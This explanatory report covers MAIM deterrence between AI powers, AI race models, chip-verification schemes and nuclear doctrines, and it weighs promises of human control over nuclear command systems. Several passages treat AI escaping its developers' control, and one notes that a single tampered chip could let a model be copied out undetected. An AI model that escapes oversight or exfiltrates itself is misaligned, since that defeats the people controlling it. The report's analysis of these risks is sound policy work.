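In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the prediction that rivals will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. To assess the prediction, Delaney imagines the United States in the lead and estimates the probability of three steps: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone (70 percent), China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).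 Together, these give a probability of about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to these estimates, since 80 percent at each step would give 51 percent. Delaney notes that the steps also affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to be prevented | A nuclear attack | Building AI that could dominate rivals or escape control |
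| How visible the act is | Unmistakable once warheads land | Gradual and partly hidden |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How the threat works | Mainly punishment | Mainly denial |
| What keeps it stable | Retaliatory forces that can survive an attack | AI projects that stay open to attack |
| Result of a mistaken response | Possibly nuclear war | An unprovoked attack on a rival's industry, which could lead to war |

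A pre-emptive attack targets an enemy who is about to strike, while a preventive war aims to remove a more distant danger. MAIM is better described as preventive war, although Hendrycks and Khoja call it pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A country training an AI model may be years away from being able to attack anyone with it, and may never intend to.

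Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, so critics should not judge it by that standard. That is a fair defence of its logic, but it also means that the record of nuclear deterrence since 1945 is not evidence that MAIM would work.

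They add that MAIM does not need attribution. A government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start, even if it would never learn who had made it fail. But at least the lower steps of the ladder do need attribution. Covert sabotage can't warn a government to stop if its engineers blame a software fault, or if its leaders blame the wrong country.

Leaving projects exposed creates a further problem, because *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls on governments to keep terrorists from stealing powerful models. Both aims may be possible, since security that stops a criminal gang may not stop a superpower. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity and build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Few governments would want to defend either choice to voters if a model were then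 stolen.

### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose using an intelligence recursion as a threshold. This is a process in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human involvement. They think it is the most plausible way for one country to leap far ahead.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that a foreign government could see this threshold coming. AI takes over research gradually. If its share of the work rises from 50 to 55 percent and then to 60, no single step looks like a reason for war. A model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, so there may be no separate project to detect. Developers can also greatly improve a model after its main training, in ways even they can't fully predict.

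States may also have little time to respond. Suppose intelligence agencies take six weeks to notice a recursion and leaders take another four to agree on a response. Those ten weeks would be soon enough if the recursion took a year to produce superintelligence, but too late if it took two months. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, while MIRI considers a much faster process plausible.

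They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold is. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker would know that taking down a power grid is a large and obvious step, while a laboratory that automates a little more of its research each month may not know that it is close to anyone's threshold.

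Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a government that threatens sabotage at a threshold already needs inspections to tell when its rival has crossed it. The government could instead threaten something it can already find, such as ordinary data centres or other industry, but that would be blackmail over assets that pose no danger.

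### Could sabotage stop a project?

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja stressed how vulnerable AI development is. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and most laboratories had lax security at the time.

MIRI expects sabotage to do little more than delay AI projects. Developers monitor training closely and can restart from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. If a similar attack disabled 11 percent of a country's AI chips, and progress depended only on the number of chips, a year's work would take about six weeks longer. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making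 progress. These exercises are few and reflect their designers' assumptions about how well sabotage works.

Physical attacks might do more damage, but Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks computing is still centralised enough to make sabotage fairly easy. Sabotage could become harder if companies learn to train models across many smaller sites.

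Sabotage that usually works may still not deter a government from trying to build superintelligence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 20 times what a government spends trying to build it. If sabotage has a 90 percent chance of stopping the attempt, the government still gets back twice what it spends, on average. Sabotage would need to work more than 95 percent of the time to make the attempt a bad bet, or more than 99.5 percent if superintelligence were worth 200 times the spending.

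A rival could deter the government with a lower chance of successful sabotage by adding a punishment. If the government expected to lose another 20 for trying, whether or not the sabotage worked, a 75 percent chance of stopping it from winning a prize worth 100 would be enough. But this moves MAIM from denial towards punishment, which MIRI considers much more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government that keeps racing despite threats. The threats would make that government spend money on protection and might steer it towards less dangerous methods. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. These are real benefits, but they amount to slowing a rival rather than deterring it.

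### Would the attacks lead to war?

Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. The government building the AI and the one threatening to sabotage it could each sincerely believe that it was defending itself, as Britain and Germany did when they built up their navies before 1914.

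Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block any later attack, so the rival would have a reason to attack early, on weaker evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could lead to war, but they blame the AI race itself. They think a country with weak AI of its own, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. In their view, an agreed escalation ladder gives such a country options short of war.

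How fast AI improves matters to both arguments. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, and advances in science and manufacturing to take years to turn into power. If so, no single moment would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. But if that happened within weeks, nobody would have time to respond. MAIM therefore works best if AI improves fast enough to frighten a rival but slowly enough for the rival to act.

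In the essay, apparently from early 2026, Mazarr reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they would stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese thinking described a long competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. This is reassuring about the near future, but it also suggests that a MAIM threat made today would sound strange to its intended audience.

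### Preparing to withstand the shock

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence on the other, keep up in AI, and make its infrastructure much harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends a more resilient AI industry and defences against AI-enabled weapons. Neither plan tries to restrict AI progress. Both borrow the reasoning behind second-strike capability, that a country confident of surviving an attack has less reason to launch one.

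Resilience makes sense against a hostile state, but it offers less protection against an AI that escapes its developers' control, and that danger is half of the case for MAIM. Mazarr's plan includes research on controlling AI, but a country can't make its rival do that research. Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, which would protect it from attack but make any later agreement much harder to verify.

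### Why the size of the disaster might not matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race to build it will intensify, particularly between the United States and China. Fear of nuclear war restrains both countries, but in a December 2025 model of the AGI race, fear of losing control of AGI does not slow them. Tan devised the first-strike condition used throughout the sections on nuclear weapons as a contrast to that model.

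Let s be the chance that the AI stays under control, V its value to the country that deploys it first, D the damage to each country if control is lost, and I the cost of deploying it. Suppose the loser of the race gains nothing. Then

value of going first = s × V − (1 − s) × D − I

value of letting the rival go first = −(1 − s) × D

The damage, D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. The country should go first whenever V is greater than I / s. If s is 50 percent and I is 1, it should go first whenever V is above 2, whether D is 100 or a million.

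Leaving the rival aside, deploying the AI is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − s) × D) / s, which is 102 when D is 100. When V is between 2 and 102, each country would deploy an AI that it expects to make it worse off, because it expects to be even worse off if the rival deploys first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as D, the damage from a potential disaster, increases. Nuclear rivals, by contrast, can avoid the damage by holding back, so a larger D makes attack less attractive.

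### Is the rival certain to go ahead?

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous AI if the first country holds back. Let r be the chance that it does. If the rival also holds back, neither country gains or loses anything. Going first is then worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − r) × (1 − s) × D) / s

The table keeps s at 50 percent and I at 1.

| Chance that the rival goes ahead anyway (r) | Value needed if D = 100 | Value needed if D = 1,000 |
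|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 12 | 102 |
| 50% | 52 | 502 |
| 0% | 102 | 1,002 |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the rival will hold back makes the size of the disaster matter again. At the bottom of the table, the race has the same thresholds as Tan's nuclear standoff. Tan's result is therefore best read as a warning about what happens when neither government expects the other to hold back any longer.

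The model also compares the two countries at a single moment, although Tan assumes that AI becomes safer with more research. If the rival deployed later and had a 70 percent chance of keeping control, waiting would reduce the expected damage. With D at 100, the value needed to justify going first would rise from 2 to 42.

Other changes make the race worse. Suppose a government believes its own AI has a 50 percent chance of staying under control and its rival's only 40 percent. If D, the damage from an uncontrolled AI, is 100, going first reduces the government's expected damage by 10. That exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so it would deploy even an otherwise worthless AI. Tan notes that leaders of several AI companies have justified racing by saying they would be more careful than their competitors.

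Tan expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow the race, because it would only raise everyone's estimate of D. But if r is below 100 percent, a disaster could slow both countries, especially if each saw that the disaster had frightened the other. Tan proposes sharing the benefits and making developers post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy an AI without a safety certificate. Promising the loser a quarter of the value raises the threshold from 2 to 4, and an equal split removes the incentive to go first. However, the winner would have to keep its promise to share after becoming powerful enough to break it.

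*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result with a model in which two countries each choose their pace without knowing the other's choice. When the perceived risks of speeding up exceed the advantage of being first, mutual restraint becomes stable, although the countries may still end up racing. A third model, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but that the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Root's results support the prediction behind MAIM that sabotage will happen, but not the hope that it will be stabilising.

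### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is against a country's own interests, even if it is likely to win. They first present the view of those who favour racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

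They think these numbers leave out too much. Racing raises the risk of losing control of AI, of someone using it to seize power, and of preventive war by a frightened rival. Winning may also bring less than total dominance. And racing makes the other country more likely to race, but in the dilemma that likelihood is fixed.

Suppose the added dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Each country then does better by holding back if the other holds back, but by racing if the other races. The numbers are meant only to rank outcomes. If they are treated as real values, they imply that a country should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will.

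Supporters of racing reasonably reply that safety researchers may need powerful AI systems, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down could slow their research too. This is a reason to continue development, but not necessarily so fast that there is no time to apply what researchers learn. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence.

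### Verified limits on chips

Since governments can't easily observe how capable a rival's AI is, MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A line there would be easier to monitor, but it would delay some of AI's benefits.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips that could prove how their owners were using them. Each AI chip would have a second processor, inside a tamper-resistant case, that reported on the chip's work or blocked forbidden uses. A country will not trust such a device if its rival could have hidden a flaw in it. The rivals could design it together and justify every choice, or each could supply its own processor for the chip, which would shut down if the two processors disagreed. Duplicating the parts might raise the added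 cost from 5 percent of a chip's price to 10 percent.

Inspectors would also watch the factories and take random chips apart. If they examined one chip in every thousand, the chance of finding at least one of n tampered chips would be

1 − 0.999^n

Inspecting a random sample of chips would have a 63 percent chance of exposing a country that had tampered with 1,000 of them. The chance would be over 99 percent for 5,000 tampered chips, but only 10 percent for 100. Sampling would therefore be good at exposing a country that tampered with enough chips to train a powerful model in secret, but poor at stopping someone from copying a finished model out of the system, which might take only one tampered chip. A country could also stockpile ordinary chips before the agreement began or build a secret factory, so Aarne and Petrie would add a register of chips and data centres and rely on intelligence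 agencies to look for violations.

The limits would need regular revision. If better software halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, then after three years a fixed limit on chips would allow models that had originally needed eight times as many chips.

Tan warns that good information could be dangerous late in a race, because a country that learned its rival was about to succeed might deploy its own unsafe AI in self-defence. This danger is smaller if the limit stops both countries well short of AGI, as MIRI wants, than if inspectors report on a race that continues.

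Verification would still depend on deterrence, since Aarne and Petrie assume that the threat of retaliation will discourage cheating once inspectors can detect it. But verification would make it much clearer what would trigger retaliation. Other countries can check an accusation that a state has 50,000 unregistered chips, but not one that its AI is doing too much of its research.

### How much of nuclear strategy applies to AI?

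*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many critics reject the comparison because AI is general-purpose, largely in private hands, easy to hide and hard to predict. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

The security dilemma applies well to AI, as it does to nuclear weapons, since a country that builds better AI to protect itself also alarms its rivals. Controlling scarce materials also applies well, with advanced chips in place of enriched uranium and plutonium. But advanced chips have many more harmless uses than bomb material does, so strict limits on them would cost the economy more.

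Second-strike capability carries over to AI only in part. A country can protect its weapons and infrastructure well enough to retaliate for an attack on its data centres. Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, suggest that the threat of such retaliation could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. This would be ordinary deterrence of a visible attack, and it would discourage the sabotage on which MAIM depends. The threat of retaliation does not protect a country in the same way against a rival's AI that has escaped control, because the rival would already be suffering the same disaster.

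Nuclear arms control depended on counting weapons, but states have no comparable way to count AI models, because anyone who has a model can copy it. Secrecy is also a poor basis for safety. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that rivals would stay close behind a secret AI project too. Its developers would then have little time for safety work, even if they thought they were far ahead.

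The history of nuclear agreements may be more useful than deterrence theory. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. China would probably see a limit on AI chips that froze the American lead much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

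## How are governments changing doctrine, and what limits have they accepted?

Russia has widened the conditions under which it says it might use nuclear weapons, and the United States is planning more options for limited nuclear strikes. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but it is building a force that could launch faster. Since February 2026 no treaty has limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised that people, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed on what this rules out. No country can check whether another is keeping its promise.

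### What each country says

The American column below comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the most recent full statement of American nuclear policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Pentagon has no plans to write a new one.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it might use nuclear weapons | In extreme circumstances, to defend its own vital interests or those of allies and partners | After an attack with weapons of mass destruction, or a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory | Only in response to a nuclear attack |
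| Non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces | Nuclear response possible for a narrow range of attacks with strategic effects | A listed condition for nuclear use | No exception to its promise |
| Launch on warning | Able to do it, but says it does not rely on it | Reliable data on a missile launch is enough | No stated policy, but improving early warning and rapid response |

President Putin approved the current Russian doctrine on 19 November 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible:

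- reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies
- the use of weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad
- actions against important state or military infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response
- conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus
- reliable data that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons have taken off and crossed the Russian border

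Under the 2020 version of Russia's nuclear doctrine, a conventional attack had to threaten "the very existence of the state" to justify nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The new version also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both, which matches how Russia sees Ukraine and its Western backers. Russia Matters' *New Principles of Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Liberalize Conditions for Use, Unsurprisingly* finds that Putin had already announced most of what is in the text.

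Read literally, the doctrine permits nuclear use in situations that have already occurred. Around the time Putin signed it, Ukraine hit Russia's Bryansk region with American ATACMS ballistic missiles, which met the first condition because it does not require the missiles to carry nuclear warheads. Russia responded two days later by firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, without a nuclear warhead. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones across the border in a single night, which arguably meets the last condition. An enemy can therefore learn from the list when Russia would feel entitled to use nuclear weapons, but little about when it would actually use them.

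The condition on infrastructure is the most worrying for a conventional war with NATO. It covers any action that would disrupt a nuclear response, whatever the attacker intended, so it could apply to attacks on the shared warning satellites, or to the unexplained computer code, that Acton describes. Russia also doesn't define "reliable data", so an officer who saw five missiles on a screen, as Petrov did in 1983, would have to decide what counts as reliable.

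### China's promise and its faster missiles

In November 2025 China published its first paper on arms control since 2005 (Rust, 2025, *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*). The paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), repeats China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It also describes work on early warning, command, rapid response and missiles that can get past defences.

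A country can launch on warning without breaking a no-first-use promise if its enemy has already attacked. But if the warning is false, that country becomes the first to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is preparing for what Chinese officers call an "early warning counterstrike". China's paper does not mention the idea.

If the promise is taken literally, an enemy could also destroy China's nuclear missiles with conventional weapons and face no nuclear response. But a Chinese government losing its whole deterrent this way might break the promise, and a careful enemy would have to plan for that.

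China says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires, but doesn't say how many weapons that is. AI Frontiers puts China's total at about 600 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the United States. Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) notes that China's policy paper doesn't commit it to limits on any particular weapon. China argues that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers. That position favors China because its arsenal is growing faster than any other country's.

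### American plans for limited nuclear war

The Pentagon is also reviewing its nuclear strategy. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, described the likely results at a conference in Omaha. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that the review will recommend more options for using nuclear weapons on a small scale. This probably means more kinds of weapons with shorter ranges and smaller explosions. The navy already plans to have a nuclear cruise missile for its ships and submarines by 2032. Both officials said America's stated policy on when it would use nuclear weapons will stay the same.

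Colby's argument about credibility resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose the United States values an ally's territory at 40 and would lose 100 in an all-out nuclear war. If a small nuclear strike has a 20 percent chance of leading to all-out war, the average loss is 20, which is less than the territory is worth, so an enemy might believe the threat. If the chance is 50 percent, the average loss is 50 and the threat is not credible. The case for limited options therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure, since two nuclear powers have never exchanged nuclear strikes.

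According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), supporters of a larger arsenal believe an enemy will answer a small strike in kind unless the United States is also clearly stronger in an all-out war. Colby seems to doubt that the United States can achieve such superiority, at least against China, since he said that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". NBC News reported that the review would put less weight on damage limitation, the mission of destroying enemy nuclear weapons before they can hit the United States.

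That change could do more for stability than anything else in the review, because the damage-limitation mission makes Russia and China fear a disarming attack. But they might not believe it, and a planner in Beijing would see little sign of a smaller ambition in American hardware. Congress has paid to reopen missile tubes on American submarines and has ordered plans to put more warheads on land-based missiles. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* lists an expansion of missile defence, through Golden Dome, among the changes in the strategy published in January.

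Correll said that combining conventional, tactical and strategic forces was meant to make enemies less willing to consider using nuclear weapons in a regional war. Neither official made clear whether the United States might use the new weapons first. Radar operators also can't tell whether a cruise missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

### Smaller arsenals

Technology has changed policy in the smaller nuclear powers as well. In 2021 Britain dropped a plan to cut its stockpile ceiling to 180 warheads and raised it to 260 instead, citing new technological threats as one reason. It also reserved the right to reconsider its promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states if an emerging technology became as dangerous as chemical or biological weapons. In 2025 France brought into service a new version of its submarine-launched missile that is better at getting past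 defences.

India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a chemical or biological attack. Pakistan makes no such promise. India now stores some missiles in sealed canisters, which can shorten launch time. In 2017 Pakistan tested the Ababeel, a missile meant to carry several warheads through Indian missile defences.

### A different idea of deterrence

Doctrines are also hard to compare because their terms differ in meaning. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) explains that *sderzhivanie*, the Russian term usually translated as deterrence, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Western writers mostly use "deterrence" to mean a threat to respond if the enemy acts. Russian strategists also include acting early to restrain the enemy, and they use conventional weapons, information and diplomacy along with nuclear threats. Russia's 2024 doctrine follows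 this idea. It describes nuclear deterrence as continuing in wartime until Russia uses nuclear weapons, and one of its aims is to end a war on terms Russia accepts.

Zatsepina argues that AI will make misunderstandings between the two traditions worse. Suppose Russia moves nuclear missiles out of their garrisons during a crisis, and American software estimates the chance that it is preparing a nuclear strike. The designers set that chance at 2 percent before the move. They assumed that Russia would move the missiles 90 percent of the time if it were preparing a strike, and 10 percent of the time, as a warning, if it were not. The software would then report a 16 percent chance of a strike. If Russian doctrine makes such warnings routine, so that the 10 percent figure should be 60 percent, the correct estimate is 3 percent.

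Human analysts make this mistake too, and Zatsepina cites research on Western experts who assume that Russians think as they do. Zatsepina argues from doctrine and official statements, and says the article offers no evidence on how Russia actually uses AI in its nuclear forces. Software might even reduce the problem, because its designers can run it with several assumptions and show leaders how much the answer changes. But AI also adds speed and the risk that every command post relies on the same wrong assumption.

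Russian military thinkers also study "reflexive control", which means shaping the information an enemy receives so that it chooses what Russia wants. An AI system that summarises intelligence for a president would be an obvious target. Zatsepina lists several ways AI might reduce the danger, such as training leaders for crises or helping diplomats understand a rival's motives, but thinks these uses depend on a level of trust that doesn't exist.

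### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to respect its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments signed nothing to replace it. *Assessing Strategic Risks after the Expiration of New START* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) argues that neither side can now reliably tell how many warheads the other has put on each missile, and that planners will therefore assume the worst.

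The treaty had stopped providing much of this information before it expired, so its expiry mainly removed the legal limits. Inspectors last visited missile bases in early 2020, before the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Satellite images can still show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads each missile carries.

The United States and Russia can both add warheads within months without building new missiles. The American Minuteman III carries one warhead but has room for three, so fully loading all 400 deployed missiles would add 800 warheads. Each of the 14 American missile submarines has four closed launch tubes, and reopening them all would make room for 56 more missiles. Russia's new Sarmat missile is large enough for 10 to 15 warheads.

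Putting the extra warheads in silos makes striking first more attractive. With one warhead in each of 400 silos, as now, an attacker that aims two warheads at each silo uses 800 to destroy 400. With three in each silo, the same attack would destroy 1,200. Extra warheads on hidden submarines do not have this effect.

### What can a frightened government do?

A government that fears for its nuclear forces has several ways to protect them, and most of them create a danger somewhere else.

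| Choice | What it protects against | Effect in a crisis | Effect on the arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weapons | Losing most of the force | Little change if they are hidden, worse if they sit in silos with several warheads each | Worse |
| More mobility | An attacker who knows where the weapons are | Better once they have dispersed, but dispersing can look like preparing for war | Usually better, because numbers matter less |
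| Launch on warning | Losing silo missiles before they can fire | Worse, because leaders have minutes to judge an alarm | Less need for extra weapons |
| Delegated authority | Losing leaders or communications | Worse, because more people can start a nuclear war | Little direct effect |
| Slower launch | False alarms and unauthorised launches | Better if the force can survive an attack, dangerous if it can't | Better if rivals do the same |

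Launch on warning is the hardest choice to judge, because it may prevent an attack but may also cause a war by mistake. If it halved the yearly chance of a surprise attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, it would prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average. But if the country had a serious false alarm every five years, and its leaders mistook one in 100 of them for an attack, it would start a nuclear war by mistake once every 500 years on average. Leaders would have to recognise 399 of every 400 false alarms to break even. A country with submarines safely at sea gains even less from launching on warning, since few enemies would attack it anyway.

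Delegating launch authority has a similar drawback. Suppose each commander with that authority has an even chance of surviving an attack on the command system and a half-percent chance of launching wrongly during a crisis. With three such commanders, the chance that at least one survives is about 88 percent, and the chance of a wrongful launch is 1.5 percent. With ten, these chances rise to 99.9 and 4.9 percent. The first few commanders provide most of the protection, but each one added increases the danger. Requiring two commanders to agree would make a wrongful launch much less likely, but they would have to be able to reach each other.

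Slower postures include storing warheads apart from missiles or waiting until a warhead has landed before retaliating. They give officers time to find a faulty chip or a stray test program. But if both sides start putting warheads back on missiles in a crisis, the one that finishes first gains an advantage and might be tempted to use it. A few submarines can reduce this problem by staying armed and hidden while all land-based forces move to slower postures.

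Cost also affects the choice, because submarines and mobile missiles cost billions of dollars and a standing order to a general costs nothing. The states least able to afford a survivable force are therefore the most likely to choose fast launch or delegation. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law fits this pattern.

### What have governments promised about AI?

No treaty restricts AI in nuclear forces. Governments have made these commitments instead:

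| Commitment | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge of 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Statement of November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | US Congress | A human in the loop for nuclear decisions |
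| UN General Assembly resolution of 2025 | More than 110 states in favour, with the United States and Russia among the few against | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI |

The 2022 pledge has the widest wording, because "informing" a decision could include early warning and intelligence. Biden and Xi covered only the decision itself. Section 1638 is a statement of policy, which a later Congress can change, and General Assembly resolutions are not binding. The United States voted against the resolution without reversing its own pledge, and the vote showed how reluctant nuclear powers are to let other countries set rules for their command systems.

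Russia has made no comparable promise. Its doctrine gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, and Zatsepina finds broad agreement among Russian officials and experts that people should keep full control. In 2021 a group of Russian defence ministry experts wanted AI to analyse the military situation to inform decisions about strategic nuclear forces, with officials making the final decision. Russian experts still debate whether to automate parts of the warning and command systems.

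AI Frontiers argues that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. China's command structure supports this, since only the chairman of its Central Military Commission can order a launch. AI Frontiers also cites a study of more than 9,000 published requests by the Chinese armed forces for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions, although the most secret projects would not have been included. If leaders want to keep this power for themselves, the promises have changed little about how a weapon would be launched. They may matter more later, by giving officials a reason to object if a frightened government considers an automatic launch system.

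### Where does human control begin?

Promises of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons might still allow two of the systems described earlier. In Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, a president chooses a response in peacetime and a machine carries it out when it detects an attack. A lawyer could argue that a human made the decision months in advance. Perimeter kept duty officers in a bunker, but no outsider knows whether they could refuse.

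The problem is harder in a warning centre. Suppose software sorts 10,000 satellite signals and shows an officer the ten it ranks as most important. The officer decides what to report, and the president decides what to do. A person decides at both stages, but neither has seen the 9,990 signals the software left out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions whether human control means much if leaders rely on AI-written assessments or have too little time to decide without them.

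A useful definition must specify how much time a person needs, which evidence must reach that person without passing through the same software, and whether an officer may refuse. None of the four commitments does this. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) objects that there are no agreed definitions, rules or means of accountability, and that nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each would apply the principle.

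The promises about nuclear launch also don't cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons following AI targeting plans could strike nuclear infrastructure and provoke retaliation, and says India launched such an attack in 2025. The claim about India goes beyond the public evidence, which shows strikes on air bases near Pakistani nuclear sites but not that AI planned them. The warning is sound, because a commander could keep every promise about nuclear launch and still let software pick a target that the enemy needs to command its nuclear forces.

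The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have a forum where they could settle some of these definitions. China has led work there on two editions of a shared glossary of nuclear terms, and a third would be a natural place to define human control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the principle into working safeguards. It appeared in November alongside a report that nuclear-weapon states had been consulting. However, China is wary of common rules and says in its 2025 paper that no measure for reducing nuclear risk can suit every nuclear power, because their forces and circumstances differ so much.

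### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

Inspectors can verify a limit on missiles because missiles are physical objects. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked alike from the outside, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart with a device that measured the neutrons from their warheads. Experts from both countries could check the device and agree on its reading.

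Under New START, inspectors could visit up to ten bases with deployed weapons each year and count the warheads on one missile at each. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and inspectors chose missiles effectively at random, ten counts would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of those missiles. To hide the extra warheads, the country would have had to remove them by hand, within hours, at whichever base the inspectors had chosen.

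AI offers nothing similar to count or measure. An inspector who examined a program on Monday could not know whether the same program was running on Tuesday. Researchers also can't yet reliably predict what a large neural network will do by examining its internals, so reading the code would not be enough. No nuclear power would let a rival study its command software, because the inspection might reveal a way to break in.

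Arms control treaties are also slow to negotiate. The United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate New START and most of another year to bring it into force. AI companies now replace their leading models every few months, so a treaty that described a particular kind of system could be out of date before anyone signed it.

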